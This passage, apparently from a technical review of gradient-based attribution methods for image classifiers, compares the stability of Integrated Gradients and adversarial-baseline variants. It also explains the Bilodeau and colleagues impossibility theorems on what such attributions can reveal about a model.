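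FRInGe also moves the picture by a gradient search, but it doesn't look for a decision boundary, so its results are only indirect evidence about adversarial baselines. Martino and Tschiatschek compared its stability with IG's on 64 pictures per network, after rescaling every heatmap to the same length. IG was more stable on four of the six networks. On InceptionV3, FRInGe's median sensitivity was 0.108, almost three times IG's 0.038.

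Zhu and colleagues claim that AttEXplore gives more stable explanations because its search paths are consistent across models. This is different from stability under small changes to the picture, because two models could produce similar heatmaps that both change a lot when the picture is slightly altered.

### When the search runs again

Adversarial Gradient Integration draws its false classes at random, so a second run can give a different heatmap for the same picture. When each run draws 20 of the 999 false classes, two runs have no class in common about two-thirds of the time. The variation should shrink as the number of classes grows. If the heatmap for a single class combined a pattern shared by all classes with a class-specific pattern of four times the variance, two single-class heatmaps would have a correlation of 0.2. Two heatmaps each averaged over 20 classes, with no class in common,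 would have a correlation of 0.83. Researchers can easily measure the actual proportions by running the method several times on each picture and correlating the heatmaps. Anyone using a randomised baseline search could report that correlation with the explanation.

Changing the baseline can affect even a method designed for stability. Myana and colleagues tested Entropy-Regularized IG with twelve baselines on two networks. On EVA-02, switching from a black baseline to Gaussian noise cut the attribution's overlap with the object's outline from 0.132 to 0.032, but slightly raised the insertion score. On ResNet101, the overlap barely changed. Using a randomly chosen solid colour made no real difference to stability on EVA-02, but worsened the relative stability measure on ResNet101 from 1.07 to 89.6.

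Perfect stability isn't the right goal, though. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that attribution methods whose output changes continuously with the input can fail to show people how to change a decision. Near some inputs, the best advice switches abruptly. For example, one applicant might do best to raise her income, while an almost identical applicant should pay off a debt. When Boundary-based IG reverses its ranking because a different boundary has become the nearest, the reversal may reflect a real switch of this kind, but it still lowers the stability score.

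### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau and colleagues start with a user who wants to learn from attributions how a model's output behaves when one feature of an input changes by up to some amount $\delta$. For example, the user may want to know whether raising the feature would raise the output or make no difference. The user sees only the attributions and must choose between two hypotheses about the model.

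A small example shows the difficulty. Consider three models with one feature and an input of 1, and let $\delta$ be 0.2:

1. The output is $x$ everywhere, so raising the feature raises the output.
2. The output is $1.25x$ up to 0.8 and stays at 1 from there on, so small changes make no difference.
3. The output is $1.5x$ up to 0.8, then $2 - x$ up to 1.2, and stays at 0.8 from there on, so raising the feature lowers the output.

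All three models output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline $x = 0$, so by completeness they all have the same attribution, 1. The attribution therefore cannot distinguish the models.

The general theorem extends this to many features. It covers methods that satisfy completeness and a limited form of linearity. This form of linearity requires that, if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. IG with a fixed baseline meets both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the baseline has values outside the range being studied and that the model can represent enough different functions, as reasonably large ReLU networks can. Under these assumptions, a model can combine any local behaviour with any attribution.

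The result is an inequality,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the first hypothesis when the second is true, and specificity is the probability of keeping the first when it is true. Each is measured on the worst model that fits the relevant hypothesis. Tossing a coin instead of using the attributions gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit. So unless the user knows something more about the model, an IG attribution can't guarantee a better answer than guessing. The theorem doesn't rule out that IG is useful for some networks.

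Bilodeau and colleagues also consider models of the form $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ disagrees with the sign of the slope for between 25 and 50 per cent of models. This claim is too broad as worded. With $n = 2$ and baselines of −0.8 and 0.8 in equal numbers, the signs disagree for about 31 per cent of models, within their stated range. With the single baseline 0.9, which also meets their condition, the signs disagree for less than 1 per cent. The claim needs a further condition, for example that the baselines average zero. This exception shows how much a baseline near the input can help with a question about small changes.

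Their experiments tested whether explanations of real networks are as unreliable as in the worst case. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, trained ten networks on each and explained 20 examples per network. For each feature, they checked whether raising it increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it, within 10 per cent of the feature's range. IG was close to chance in almost every experiment. An all-zero baseline generally did worse than one with every feature at its minimum, though both were often near chance. On the tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, sometimes did much better. On images, all the methods were close to chance.

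### Do the theorems reach adversarial baselines?

The main theorem fixes the baseline before the model varies, whereas an adversarial search computes a new baseline for each model. Methods that use such a search also break linearity, even in this limited form. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Adversarial Gradient Integration, Boundary-based IG or the other methods whose baselines come from the model. This is an inference from the theorem's definitions, and Bilodeau and colleagues don't state it.

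Boundary-based IG can still have the problem the theorem describes, even though the theorem doesn't cover it. Suppose the three models above are classifiers that change their prediction when the output reaches zero. The nearest boundary point is then $x = 0$ for each, so Boundary-based IG gives all three an attribution of 1, as IG does with a fixed baseline at zero.

Adversarial Gradient Integration can distinguish those three, because its search starts in a different direction or doesn't move. But it fails on an easier pair, the linear models $x$ and $2 - x$. At the input 1, the search moves left to the boundary at 0 for the first model and right to the boundary at 2 for the second. Both attributions are 1, although raising the feature has opposite effects on the two models. IG with a fixed baseline at zero correctly distinguishes them, giving 1 and −1.

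A user who can also see the baseline would notice that the search moved in opposite directions. Dividing each attribution by the distance from the baseline to the input gives average slopes of 1 and −1. So software that shows only the heatmap leaves out the adversarial example, which can be more useful than the heatmap for deciding what to change.

The theorem might also not apply to a very close adversarial baseline, because such a baseline could lie inside the range the user cares about. But Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for sufficiently small changes the user can already answer the question reliably from the plain gradient, without a baseline or a search. The hard cases are changes of moderate size, such as the 10 per cent in their experiments. A baseline that differs from the picture by a fraction of a per cent per pixel covers only a small part of that range.

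For those cases they recommend testing the model directly. To find out whether one feature matters, try random values of it and see whether the output moves. They assume that the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input. Then $n$ trials detect an effect larger than $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$ with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n .$$

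With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials detect the effect 92 per cent of the time and never give a false positive. For ten features that may act together, such as the pixels of a watermark, a detection rate above 90 per cent requires an estimated 20,000 trials. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features, so such trials can settle a specific suspicion about a few pixels but can't replace a heatmap of the whole picture.
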